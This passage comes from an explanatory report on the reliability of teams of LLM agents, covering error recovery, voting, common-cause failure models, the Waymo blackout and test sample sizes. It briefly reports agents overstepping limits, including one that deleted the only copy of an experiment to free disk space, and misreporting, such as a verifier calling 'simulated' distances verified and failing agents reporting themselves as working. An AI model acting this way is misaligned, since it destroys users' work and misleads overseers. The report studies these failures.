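At least one such error occurred in 54% of the successful runs and 75% of the failed ones. The model marked 3,044 errors in all. Huang and colleagues set aside 1,114 that were trivial or hard to classify, such as a repeated tool call. The table shows what happened to the other 1,930.

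| What happened to the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 619 | 32.1% |
| The agent got round it by another route | 435 | 22.5% |
| A coordinating agent redirected the work | 298 | 15.4% |
| Another agent repaired it | 42 | 2.2% |
| Later steps used the error unrepaired | 536 | 27.8% |

The teams absorbed or repaired 72.2% of these errors and let the rest propagate. In about three-quarters of the absorbed cases, the agent that made the error also dealt with it. Peers rarely made repairs, perhaps partly because three of the nine combinations used a system built around one assistant and a proxy, which left almost no other agent to act as a peer. Still, putting several agents in a team clearly does not ensure that they routinely fix one another's mistakes.

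The 72.2% figure overstates how well teams recover from errors in general, because the definition excludes errors that decided the outcome. A run could also absorb an error and still fail, and 1,297 of the 1,394 absorbed errors occurred in failed runs. Another 51 errors propagated unrepaired in runs that succeeded, and judging those runs by their results would have missed them.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether correcting an error would have changed the result. They restored a team to the moment of an error, corrected the faulty step and let the team continue. For comparison, they replayed the same run without the correction. In four of seven combinations, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than replaying alone. In the other three, it made no clear difference. Gemini wrote the corrections, so some of the gain may come from its ability and not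 just from removing an error. Even so, many errors that seemed unimportant in the record had probably reduced the team's chances of success.

### Redundancy over time

Redundancy can also postpone failure without making a system last longer. Suppose that three units run in parallel, that the system works as long as at least two of them do, and that a failed unit stays failed. If each unit is still working with probability r, the system is working with probability

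R = 3r² − 2r³.

If each unit fails at a constant rate of 1% per day, the probability r that it still works after t days is e^(−0.01t). The table compares one unit, three units without replacement, and three units with an engineer replacing the failed ones every ten days.

| Day | One unit | Three, no replacement | Three, replacement every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
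| 30 | 74.1% | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 49.7% | 49.5% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 30.6% | 77.3% |

If failed units are not replaced, three units are more reliable than one at first, but less reliable after about 69 days, when r drops below one half. With three units running, the first failure comes after 33 days on average. The system then needs both remaining units, and one of them fails after another 50 days on average. The mean life is therefore 83 days, compared with 100 for a single unit. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, gives the same ratio of five-sixths but warns that mean life is a poor guide when a system must stay highly reliable. In this example, three units stay above 95% reliability for more than 14 days, compared with only five for a single unit.

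Adding more voting units does not solve the problem. As their number grows, the mean life of the group falls towards 69 days, because half of a large group will have failed by about then. UHCL's course notes, *N-Modular Redundancy*, give this limit as 0.69 of a single unit's mean life.

Regular replacement works because it restores the system to three good units before a second one is likely to fail. The system then has a 97.5% chance of surviving each ten-day period, and about a 77% chance of surviving ten in a row. But somebody has to notice that a unit has failed, and masking makes that harder.

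If no spare is available, switching off a good unit can improve the chance of survival. After the first failure, the NASA Office of Logic Design's method removes the failed unit and one of the two good ones, since a single unit is more likely to survive than a pair that must both work. In the example, this raises the chance of survival at 100 days from 31% to 53%. The drawback for learned agents is that no second agent is left to disagree with the one still running.

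Voting more often on smaller pieces of work also helps. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of running for the required time. Triplicating the whole computer would lower that chance to 31%, but dividing it into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise it to about 95% with perfect voters, because the system would then fail only if two copies of the same module failed. Voting at each step of a long task has a similar advantage over voting once at the end.

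#### How far the comparison with hardware goes

Learned agents can build up faults during use, much as hardware wears out. An agent that runs for weeks may store a false fact in its memory or gradually stop following its instructions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) reports that agents' adherence to rules fell from 94% in their first ten sessions to 61% in sessions 180 to 200, and that failing components continued to report themselves as working. Liu also claims that such decay is inevitable, which one company's records cannot establish, and proposes that company's own product as a remedy. But if agents do drift at different times, regularly restarting them with clean memories should help in the same way as replacing failed units.

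The comparison does not hold for misconceptions that the agents share from the start. If three copies of a model all misunderstand the same 2% of tasks, they are wrong on those tasks from the first day, and replacing them with fresh copies changes nothing. Updates also conflict with the formula's assumption that units fail independently, because a developer who changes the underlying model changes every copy at once.

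Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents to estimate how often a restart would be enough. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have sufficed in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The remaining four involved corrupted information that the agents shared.

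### Errors that surface many steps later

On long tasks, an error can do most of its damage before anyone sees a symptom. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In an extreme case they describe from an earlier study, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

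In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief.

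Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures do not show how often such evidence leads agents to correct themselves and succeed. They used a language model to label the runs and did not have people check its labels. On the 88 runs that already had human labels, the model placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human choice 59% of the time. When it disagreed, it usually chose an earlier step.

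*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs by single agents on software, computer-use and science tasks. After a clear first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of cases and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this clustering may come from difficult tasks, where errors are common anyway, but an uncorrected mistake also gives later steps a false starting point.

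These results seem to conflict with the 72.2% of errors that teams absorbed in *MASIF*, probably because the studies counted different things. Huang and colleagues counted only errors that did not decide the outcome. Rahman and colleagues counted mistakes that took the agent off any path to a solution, and they scored an agent as recovering only if it solved the task.

Checking the end of a run is a poor way to find such mistakes, because in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Successful runs can also do damage. In one run that passed its test, an agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible.

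An external check during the work can matter more than an agent's ability to recognise its own errors. In software engineering, agents failed to recognise the error on their own in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests led them back to the problem. In computer use, agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks.

### Exposing hidden errors

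The easiest measure is to record every member's answer and count how often the majority overrules each member. Suppose the error rate of one of the five agents in the earlier example doubles from 10% to 20%. Over 1,000 tasks, the expected number of wrong outputs rises from about 9 to 13. That change would be hard to distinguish from chance even if somebody found every wrong output. But the number of times the majority overrules that agent rises from about 98 to 193, which is easy to see and requires no answer key. arc42's *N-Version Redundancy and Voting* recommends tracking such masked faults in production as an early sign that a unit is getting worse. The record does not reveal errors that all the members share.

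When members disagree, engineers should examine both sides. Bishop compares experiments in which researchers ran several versions of a program on the same inputs to find faults. In the reactor project, researchers investigated every version after any disagreement and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, researchers counted a fault as found only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty version, and they detected 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The programs also differed, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap. But engineers who examine only the minority will miss the majority's fault whenever a lone dissenter is right. The reactor team also retested the programs after each repair, because removing one fault can reveal another that it had hidden.

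Planting known errors tests whether the alarms work. An engineer can make one member give a wrong answer, then confirm that the vote overrules it and that somebody receives an alert. Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If the checks find 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones, they are probably finding about 80% of all errors, which suggests that around 30 real errors are still hidden. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones.

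The test should measure both whether agents finish the task and whether they find the planted error. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) gave agents partly completed tasks containing 14 types of error, some planted and some natural. GPT-4o completed 92% of the tasks in which the error was recent, but scored only 59 out of 100 for diagnosing the error and 39 for revising its plan. When errors had spread over several rounds, it still completed 92%, but its diagnosis and revision scores fell to 54 and 33. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on recent errors, with 79 for diagnosis and 55 for revision, but it also completed many more tasks than one would expect from its diagnoses. The tools in this benchmark were simulated, so undiagnosed errors may cause more failures in real tasks.

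Intermediate work also needs checking, because a final answer may hide earlier errors. When agents review a change, recording and comparing their verdicts on each criterion makes a missed security flaw visible even if the change fails for another reason. In long tasks, important beliefs need to be checked against the files, web pages or measurements they came from before later steps rely on them. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of their failed runs, and that rechecking beliefs against the environment could have caught it in 43%. They did not rerun the tasks with these checks.

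A general-purpose model may not be good enough at finding errors. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in long runs, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of them. They trained a much smaller model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it did better. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench.

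The record should also show which agent produced the final answer. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 runs in one widely used collection of agent failures, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then printed an answer that no agent had given. In 21 of those 25 runs, the people who labelled the failures had blamed one of the other agents.

The right repair for a failing member depends on the cause. If its memory has become corrupted, restarting it from a clean copy may be enough, as long as the new member does not load the same false entry from a shared store. If it has a misconception, the engineer needs to replace it with a different model or change the instructions. Frequent dissent alone is not a good reason to replace an agent, because an engineer who removes every dissenter will be left with members that agree even when they are wrong.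 The engineer can run a small set of graded cases at each replacement date to check whether the dissenter or the majority has been getting worse.

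## Working out how often failures will come, and how many at once

A graded test shows how often each agent is wrong and how often all the agents are wrong together. From these rates, an engineer can estimate how often the ensemble will fail and how many agents will be wrong when it does. The simplest method comes from nuclear safety, where analysts have to allow for a single cause, such as debris in the cooling water, disabling several pumps at once.

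### The common-cause model

The model divides tasks into two groups. On a share π of them, a common cause makes every agent fail. On the rest, the agents err independently, each with probability q. An agent's overall error rate is then

p = π + (1 − π)q,

and the majority fails at the rate

π + (1 − π)M(q),

where M(q) is the failure rate for a majority of independent agents, from the binomial sum used earlier.

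Take the five agents that are each wrong on 10% of two-way tasks, and suppose that 2% of tasks defeat all five, perhaps because the request leaves out a document. To keep each agent's total at 10%, q must be 0.08/0.98, or about 8.2%. A majority of five such agents fails on 0.48% of the ordinary tasks, so the ensemble fails on

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048 = 2.47%

of all tasks. That is nearly three times the 0.86% expected under independence, but still only a quarter of one agent's error rate. The table gives the expected counts over 100,000 tasks.

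| Agents wrong | Vote | Majority answer | Tasks if errors are independent | Tasks with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | right | 59,049 | 64,019 |
| 1 | 4–1 | right | 32,805 | 28,453 |
| 2 | 3–2 | right | 7,290 | 5,058 |
| 3 | 3–2 | wrong | 810 | 450 |
| 4 | 4–1 | wrong | 45 | 20 |
| 5 | 5–0 | wrong | 1 | 2,000 |

About 81% of the ensemble's failures are now unanimous, compared with one in 856 if the agents failed independently. Disagreement among the agents is therefore a poor warning of failure. If an engineer sends every split vote to a person, that person has to review 34% of the tasks and sees only 19% of the failures.

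A unanimous vote is also less reliable than a 4–1 vote in this example. It is wrong 3% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a 4–1 vote, because a single dissenter rules out the common cause. This assumes that the common cause always makes all five agents wrong. If it often left one agent unaffected, a 4–1 vote would be suspect too.

This pattern is hard to detect from the correlation between pairs of agents. In the example, the correlation of right/wrong outcomes is only 0.18, which amounts to 2.9 effective votes. The hidden-score model gives the same error rates and the same correlation when the agents' scores correlate at about 0.4, but it predicts that the majority will fail on 4.5% of tasks and that only 7% of those failures will be unanimous. Difficulty varies gradually in that model, so in most majority failures one or two agents still answer correctly. In Chen's mathematics test, all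 the agents were wrong together more often than the hidden-score model predicted, which suggests that real ensembles combine the two patterns. An engineer should therefore count how many agents are wrong on each graded task and compare the distribution of those counts with the predictions of both models.

#### Causes that defeat only some agents

Reliability engineers call the two-group version the beta-factor model, where β is the share of each component's failures that come from the common cause (here 20%). The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*). But a common cause may affect only some agents, such as three out of five that share a base model.

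The alpha-factor model allows for this. It counts nₖ, the number of failure events in which exactly k of m components fail from the same cause, and divides by the total:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that about one failure event in 93 disables both pumps in a pair of motor-driven pumps at American nuclear plants. This share, called α₂, is 1.07% overall, but 3.5% for environmental causes, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults.

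The failures of learned agents can overlap far more than those of pumps. Two typical judges in Kohli's panel were both wrong on roughly 41% of the items that at least one of them missed, compared with about 19% if their errors were independent. These percentages count every joint error, whatever its cause, whereas the pump figure counts only failures with a shared cause, but the difference is still large. An engineer could estimate alpha factors for agents by reading the failed tasks and recording the cause of each failure and how many agents it affected.

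### The share of joint failures and their number

Redundancy usually makes a larger share of failures joint, because voting removes isolated errors and leaves the shared ones. People often confuse this with joint failures becoming more common. The larger share does not imply that, as the example shows when the number of agents changes.

| Agents | Majority wrong | All agents wrong | Share of failures that are unanimous |
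|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.85% | 2.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 2.47% | 2.00% | 81% |
| 7 | 2.12% | 2.00% | 94% |

The rate at which all members are wrong together hardly changes. Unanimous failures make up a larger share of the total because the other failures disappear. Similarly, when agent-written programs voted, the worst version was outvoted, but the geometry mistake the programs shared remained.

In nuclear plants, by contrast, the number of common-cause failures fell, while the share that disabled a whole group of components stayed about the same. According to Ma and colleagues, common-cause failures fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Those that disabled a whole group, called complete failures, fell from 5.0 a year to 0.5, and made up about 15% of the total in both periods.

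A high share of joint failures can still make the average failure more harmful. In the five-agent example, the ensemble fails a quarter as often as one agent, so it does more harm overall only if its average failure does more than four times as much harm as a single agent's. If split failures do the same harm as a single agent's errors, unanimous ones would have to do about 4.8 times as much to reach that threshold. That is plausible when the error would have been easy to correct early but nobody questions the answer for months.

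Relying more heavily on an ensemble can also let more failures through. Suppose a person checks 80% of a single agent's answers and catches every error among them. Errors then slip through on 2% of tasks. If the person keeps checking 80% of answers after the engineer installs the five-agent ensemble, errors slip through on only 0.5% of tasks. If the person trusts the vote and checks only 10%, errors slip through on 2.2%, slightly more than with the single agent. An organisation that gives the ensemble five times as many tasks will also have more failures in total than it had with one agent.

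These calculations assume that the agents only vote. If each agent can delete a database by itself, each added agent creates another way to lose it.

### Whether redundancy makes people less careful

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004):

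1. The guards may have a common weakness. Norman's comparison is a DC-10 airliner that lost all its redundant hydraulic lines because they ran through the same damaged part of the fuselage.
2. Each person may do less when others share the job. Psychologists have found the same effect in witnesses to a crime, who are less likely to report it when there are more of them.
3. People may take more risks because they believe the system is safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

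Norman illustrates the second reason with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suggests that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. The crash alone doesn't establish this, because the reviewers may all have lacked the same information.

How much harm this loss of effort does depends on its size. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared it with models in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If one successful guard is enough and the guards succeed independently, the force as a whole has these chances of success:

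| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. With a 5% loss of effort per extra guard, adding guards nearly always helps. Bunn points out that no public data existed on which curve was right, and that some effects of adding guards improve security. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are possible, but not how strong they are among real guards.

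Among learned agents, an engineer can largely prevent this loss of effort by having each agent work without knowing about the others. It is harder to prevent among the people who use the ensemble, because they know about the vote, and a 5–0 result looks like a good reason not to check. Designers can make the same mistake, as those of the Boeing 777 did. Sagan's argument doesn't predict how much checking will decline, so an engineer should record how often users check answers, especially unanimous ones, before and after the ensemble is introduced.

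### When shared errors hurt and when they help

A vote can't correct shared errors, but they are sometimes better than separate errors. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, explain this with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. Δ is the chance that both are wrong minus the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

If the system fails only when both beliefs are wrong, it fails with probability 0.04 + Δ. If it fails when either belief is wrong, it fails with probability 0.36 − Δ, because overlapping errors affect fewer cases in total. When the two beliefs are always wrong together, Δ is 0.16 and both systems fail 20% of the time. Compared with independent errors, the first system then fails five times as often, up from 4%, while the second system's failure rate drops from 36%.

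The same calculation for the five agents, each still wrong on 10% of tasks, gives these failure rates:

| The system needs | Independent errors | 2% common cause | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent to be right | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |
| A majority to be right | 0.86% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Every agent to be right | 41% | 36% | 10% |

The first row describes a system in which an external check can pick out any right answer, and the last describes a pipeline in which each agent does one stage and any mistake spoils the result. It may therefore be sensible to use copies of one model for every stage of the pipeline, but only if the copies fail on the same jobs. Reviewers for that pipeline need to be agents that fail on different jobs.

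#### Three observers in a card game

Beaumaster and Schrater tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from teammates. Each of four players secretly followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints, so the other three had to work out which. If all three guessed wrong, nobody would give that player a hint that would save an important card.

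Five language models read the record of the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Each model produced four samples per game, which represented different observers. The table covers the players for whom the record contained evidence.

| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer misreads a player | 32% | 11% |
| All three misread the player, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
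| All three misread the player, observed | 16% | 9% |
| When one sample is wrong, the other three are too | 41% | 78% |
| Independent observers that three are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row gives the number of independent observers that would all be wrong at once equally often, so it differs from the effective number of votes. Joint misreadings became less common as the models improved, but they made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Most samples for players who had received no hint chose the convention that the prompt listed first. With those players included, the all-wrong rate fell only from 17.8% to 16.2%.

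As models improve, the errors that their copies make separately seem to disappear first. In the five-agent example, suppose that better training cuts each agent's error rate from 10% to 6%, but all five still fail on the same 2% of tasks. The majority's failure rate falls only from 2.47% to 2.06%, and 97% of the remaining failures are unanimous.

More thinking did not help Opus 5.5 either. At maximum effort it used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent observers. Teams drawn from four different Claude models were less accurate than teams of Opus copies, but all three observers misread a player at the same time less often (7.5% compared with 9.0%).

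The researchers also gave simulated teams wrong beliefs while keeping accuracy fixed. In games where the team could survive at least one mistake, making all observers share a misreading removed 17% to 35% of the gain available from knowing the conventions. The team lost 28% to 36% more of the misread player's critical cards, as expected when one correct observer would have been enough to prevent the loss.

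#### Predictions that failed

The evidence that shared errors can help is weaker. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted a net benefit in games where the first mistake ends play, but found a change of only 0.009 on their scale, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.030. Shared errors led to fewer fatal mistakes in those games but also left critical cards without a correct observer, and the two effects cancelled out. A real task can contain both kinds of risk, so an engineer cannot always predict the overall effect from the rules alone.

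Of the researchers' 73 preregistered predictions, 48 held, three held in part, 21 failed and one went unscored. One failure concerned their proposed test for deciding whether to deploy a team. The test plants wrong beliefs singly and in pairs, measures the harm they do, and weights that harm by how often the model makes the errors separately and together. On 57 combinations of language model and task setting, it approved no clearly harmful deployments in any of 20 random splits of the data, while a rule based on accuracy approved an average of 3.2 per split. The new test also rejected more deployments that would have helped, 9.3 compared with 7.5. On a different kind of model, the researchers predicted that it would approve no harmful deployments, but it approved one across the 20 splits. A correction for three errors occurring together was expected to improve the test's estimates in at least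 15 splits but did so in only six.

People share errors too. In data from a forecasting tournament, three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with 0.15% if their errors had been independent. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no extra errors. Forecasters on the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so some of the difference could come from who joined them, but the result resembles the loss of independence among debating models.

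### Robotaxis in a power cut

Copies of one policy can fail together even if they don't vote or communicate. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis blocked traffic by stopping at intersections, sometimes in the middle of them. One resident saw five crowding a single intersection.

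According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes, as a precaution, ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut made many cars ask for confirmation at about the same time, and the backlog left some of them waiting in the road.

A rule that works for one car can overload a shared backup when hundreds of cars follow it at once. Suppose that remote workers can answer 300 requests an hour for a fleet of 800 cars. If each car asks for help once every ten hours, at unrelated times, 80 requests arrive per hour and nobody waits long. If a power cut turns off the traffic signals and makes each car ask once an hour, the queue grows by 500 requests every hour. Testing one car at one unlit signal would not reveal this problem.

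In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total is not a count of the cars stopped by dark traffic signals. Requests for help rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

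The city's account shows why it mattered how many cars failed at once. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported autonomous-vehicle incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one vehicle. One stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because stopping new rides does not clear cars already in the road.

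The power cut also strained the people who might have moved the cars. SFMTA reports that emergency calls were about 40% above average and calls to the fire department 58% above. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials agreed at a later city hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. A backup offers much less protection than its performance on an ordinary day suggests if the event that causes the failures also disables or overloads the backup.

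Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Making each car slightly better at crossing dark intersections would reduce the requests, but it would not ensure that the company could handle a surge from another cause.

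Waymo has made changes of both kinds. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. One advantage of copying is that a single update can correct every car that runs the same policy, but a bad update would reach every car too. Power cuts are only one common cause of failures. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm.

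## Testing an ensemble and stating how reliable it is

Predictions of how often an ensemble will fail depend on rates that have to be measured, such as how often a common cause makes every agent fail. They can also leave out parts of the system that the agents rely on. Anyone judging a finished ensemble therefore has to test the whole system and state its failure rate as a range, and the conditions under which that range holds.

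### What the test has to cover

A failure rate means little until the engineer has specified what counts as a failure and which cases the system will face. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that this is because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile, which is the mix of cases that users send. The mix can matter more than the choice of agents. If an ensemble fails on 1% of domestic invoices and 20% of foreign ones, its failure rate is 10.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but just under 2% at a company that receives only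 5% of its invoices from abroad.

The assessment then goes as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a failure before running anything, and separate harmless failures from serious ones.
2. Estimate the mix of cases from records of use, and draw the test cases at random from that mix.
3. Run every agent and the complete system on the same cases, and keep each agent's answer.
4. Test the parts that all the agents share, including any step that prepares their input and the rule that combines their answers.
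5. Recalculate the system's failure rate for several values of the common-cause share.
6. Report the resulting range, the mix of cases, the versions of the models and the number of independent cases.

The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. If agents keep memories between tasks, an early error can affect later tasks, so the engineer should count a whole session as one case.

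Shared parts can dominate the result. If a shared input step fails on a share u of cases, the voter on a share v, and the agents' majority on a share F, the system fails on

u + (1 − u)[v + (1 − v)F].

With u and v at 1% each and F at 0.5%, the system fails on about 2.5% of cases. Even perfect agents would only lower that to 2%.

### Three models reading hazard pages

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks up chemical hazards. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another captures the page as images, and a third reads the images and lists the official hazard statements. The researchers replaced the single reader with three models and kept each statement that a majority of them reported. They counted an answer as correct only if the list matched the agency's record exactly.

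Each model read the saved pages for each of nine substances ten times. Two of the substances have one hazard statement and seven have several. Three of the 270 calls produced no answer because of server errors. To calculate overall failure rates, the researchers assumed that 20% of requests in practice would concern substances with one statement.

| Reader | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate | Chance of ten correct answers in a row |
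|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 69–99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 26–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% | 0.9–1.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | – | 3.6–6.2% | 53–70% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 60–89% |

The ranges show how far the estimates move when the assessor starts from different assumptions about likely failure rates. They are not 95% intervals, and they leave out the chance variation in a small sample.

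The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual errors, but the best model, GPT-5-mini, had made none of them. Voting therefore protected the system from the two weaker models' errors without clearly improving on GPT-5-mini alone.

#### Overlap, the voter and the shared steps

The calculated range assumes that the models fail independently. On that assumption, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. If Gemini had failed only on pages that Qwen also misread, the vote would have failed on about 8% of requests, even with the same number of errors from each model.

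Tunctürk and colleagues varied the common-cause share, which they defined as a share of the best model's failures. Raising it from zero to 100% moved the top of the vote's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best model rarely fails. This test does not cover errors shared by just the two weaker models, which can outvote the best one, so an engineer should vary that overlap too.

The table assumes a voter that fails once in 1,000 requests. A voter that failed on 5% of requests would raise the system's failure rate to between 8.3% and 10.8%. The range for Gemini alone is 8.2% to 12.6%, so the three-model system would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, its middle member.

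The vote's only actual failure also came from its rule for combining answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and the rule then required the two remaining models to agree. Qwen had left out a statement, so the system left it out too. The researchers' calculation did not include this fallback. They recommend testing the combining rule as a separate component, including what it does when an agent is unavailable.

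The failure rates also exclude errors in finding and capturing a page, because the readers worked from saved pages. If the first agent fetched the wrong page on 2% of requests, all three readers would receive that page, and the calculated range for the vote's failure rate would rise to 5.5–8.1%.

#### Why ninety runs are not ninety cases

All 30 of Qwen's errors came from three substances, which it got wrong every time, and all seven of Gemini's came from one substance. Running a model ten times on the same page measures how consistent it is, but adds little evidence about how it will handle other pages.

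GPT-5-mini's 90 correct answers also cover only nine substances. Ninety independent cases without a failure would put its failure rate below 3.3% with 95% confidence, but nine would only put it below 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the range became 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the calculated vote. These ranges overlap too much to show which system is more reliable. The researchers also chose the substances for convenience, and the models may have seen the classifications in training.

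#### A more defensible claim

Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that more agents give "a more defensible reliability claim, not automatically a more reliable system". The claim is easier to defend because the assessor can trace the failure rate to the agents, their overlap and the voter, and see which evidence would change it. In this study, better evidence about the agents would have narrowed the range more than better evidence about the mix of requests.

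Voting also protects against choosing a bad member, as it did with the agent-written programs. Here the evidence for preferring GPT-5-mini to Gemini comes from only one substance out of nine. Picking one of the three models at random would give an average failure rate of about 14% on the assumed mix, compared with about 1% for the vote. Once a larger test has shown which model is best, using that model alone may be better than voting.

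### How many cases a test needs

If an ensemble has no joint failures in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true joint-failure rate p is about 3/n. This bound comes from setting the probability of no joint failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models.

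Small tests can rule out common failures, since 299 cases without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failure-free cases, and below one in 10,000 about 30,000. The ten agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) contain between 45 and 607 tasks, so even a perfect score on the largest would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.5%.

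A system must be much more reliable than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing the test. A system with one joint failure in 20,000 cases meets a limit of one in 10,000, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

These sample sizes assume that the cases resemble those in use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of the joint failures, 30,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of only one in 5,000. If the grader shares a misconception with the agents, the test provides no evidence about the resulting errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader now limit confidence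 more than the number of cases does.

### Why multiplying failure rates is no substitute

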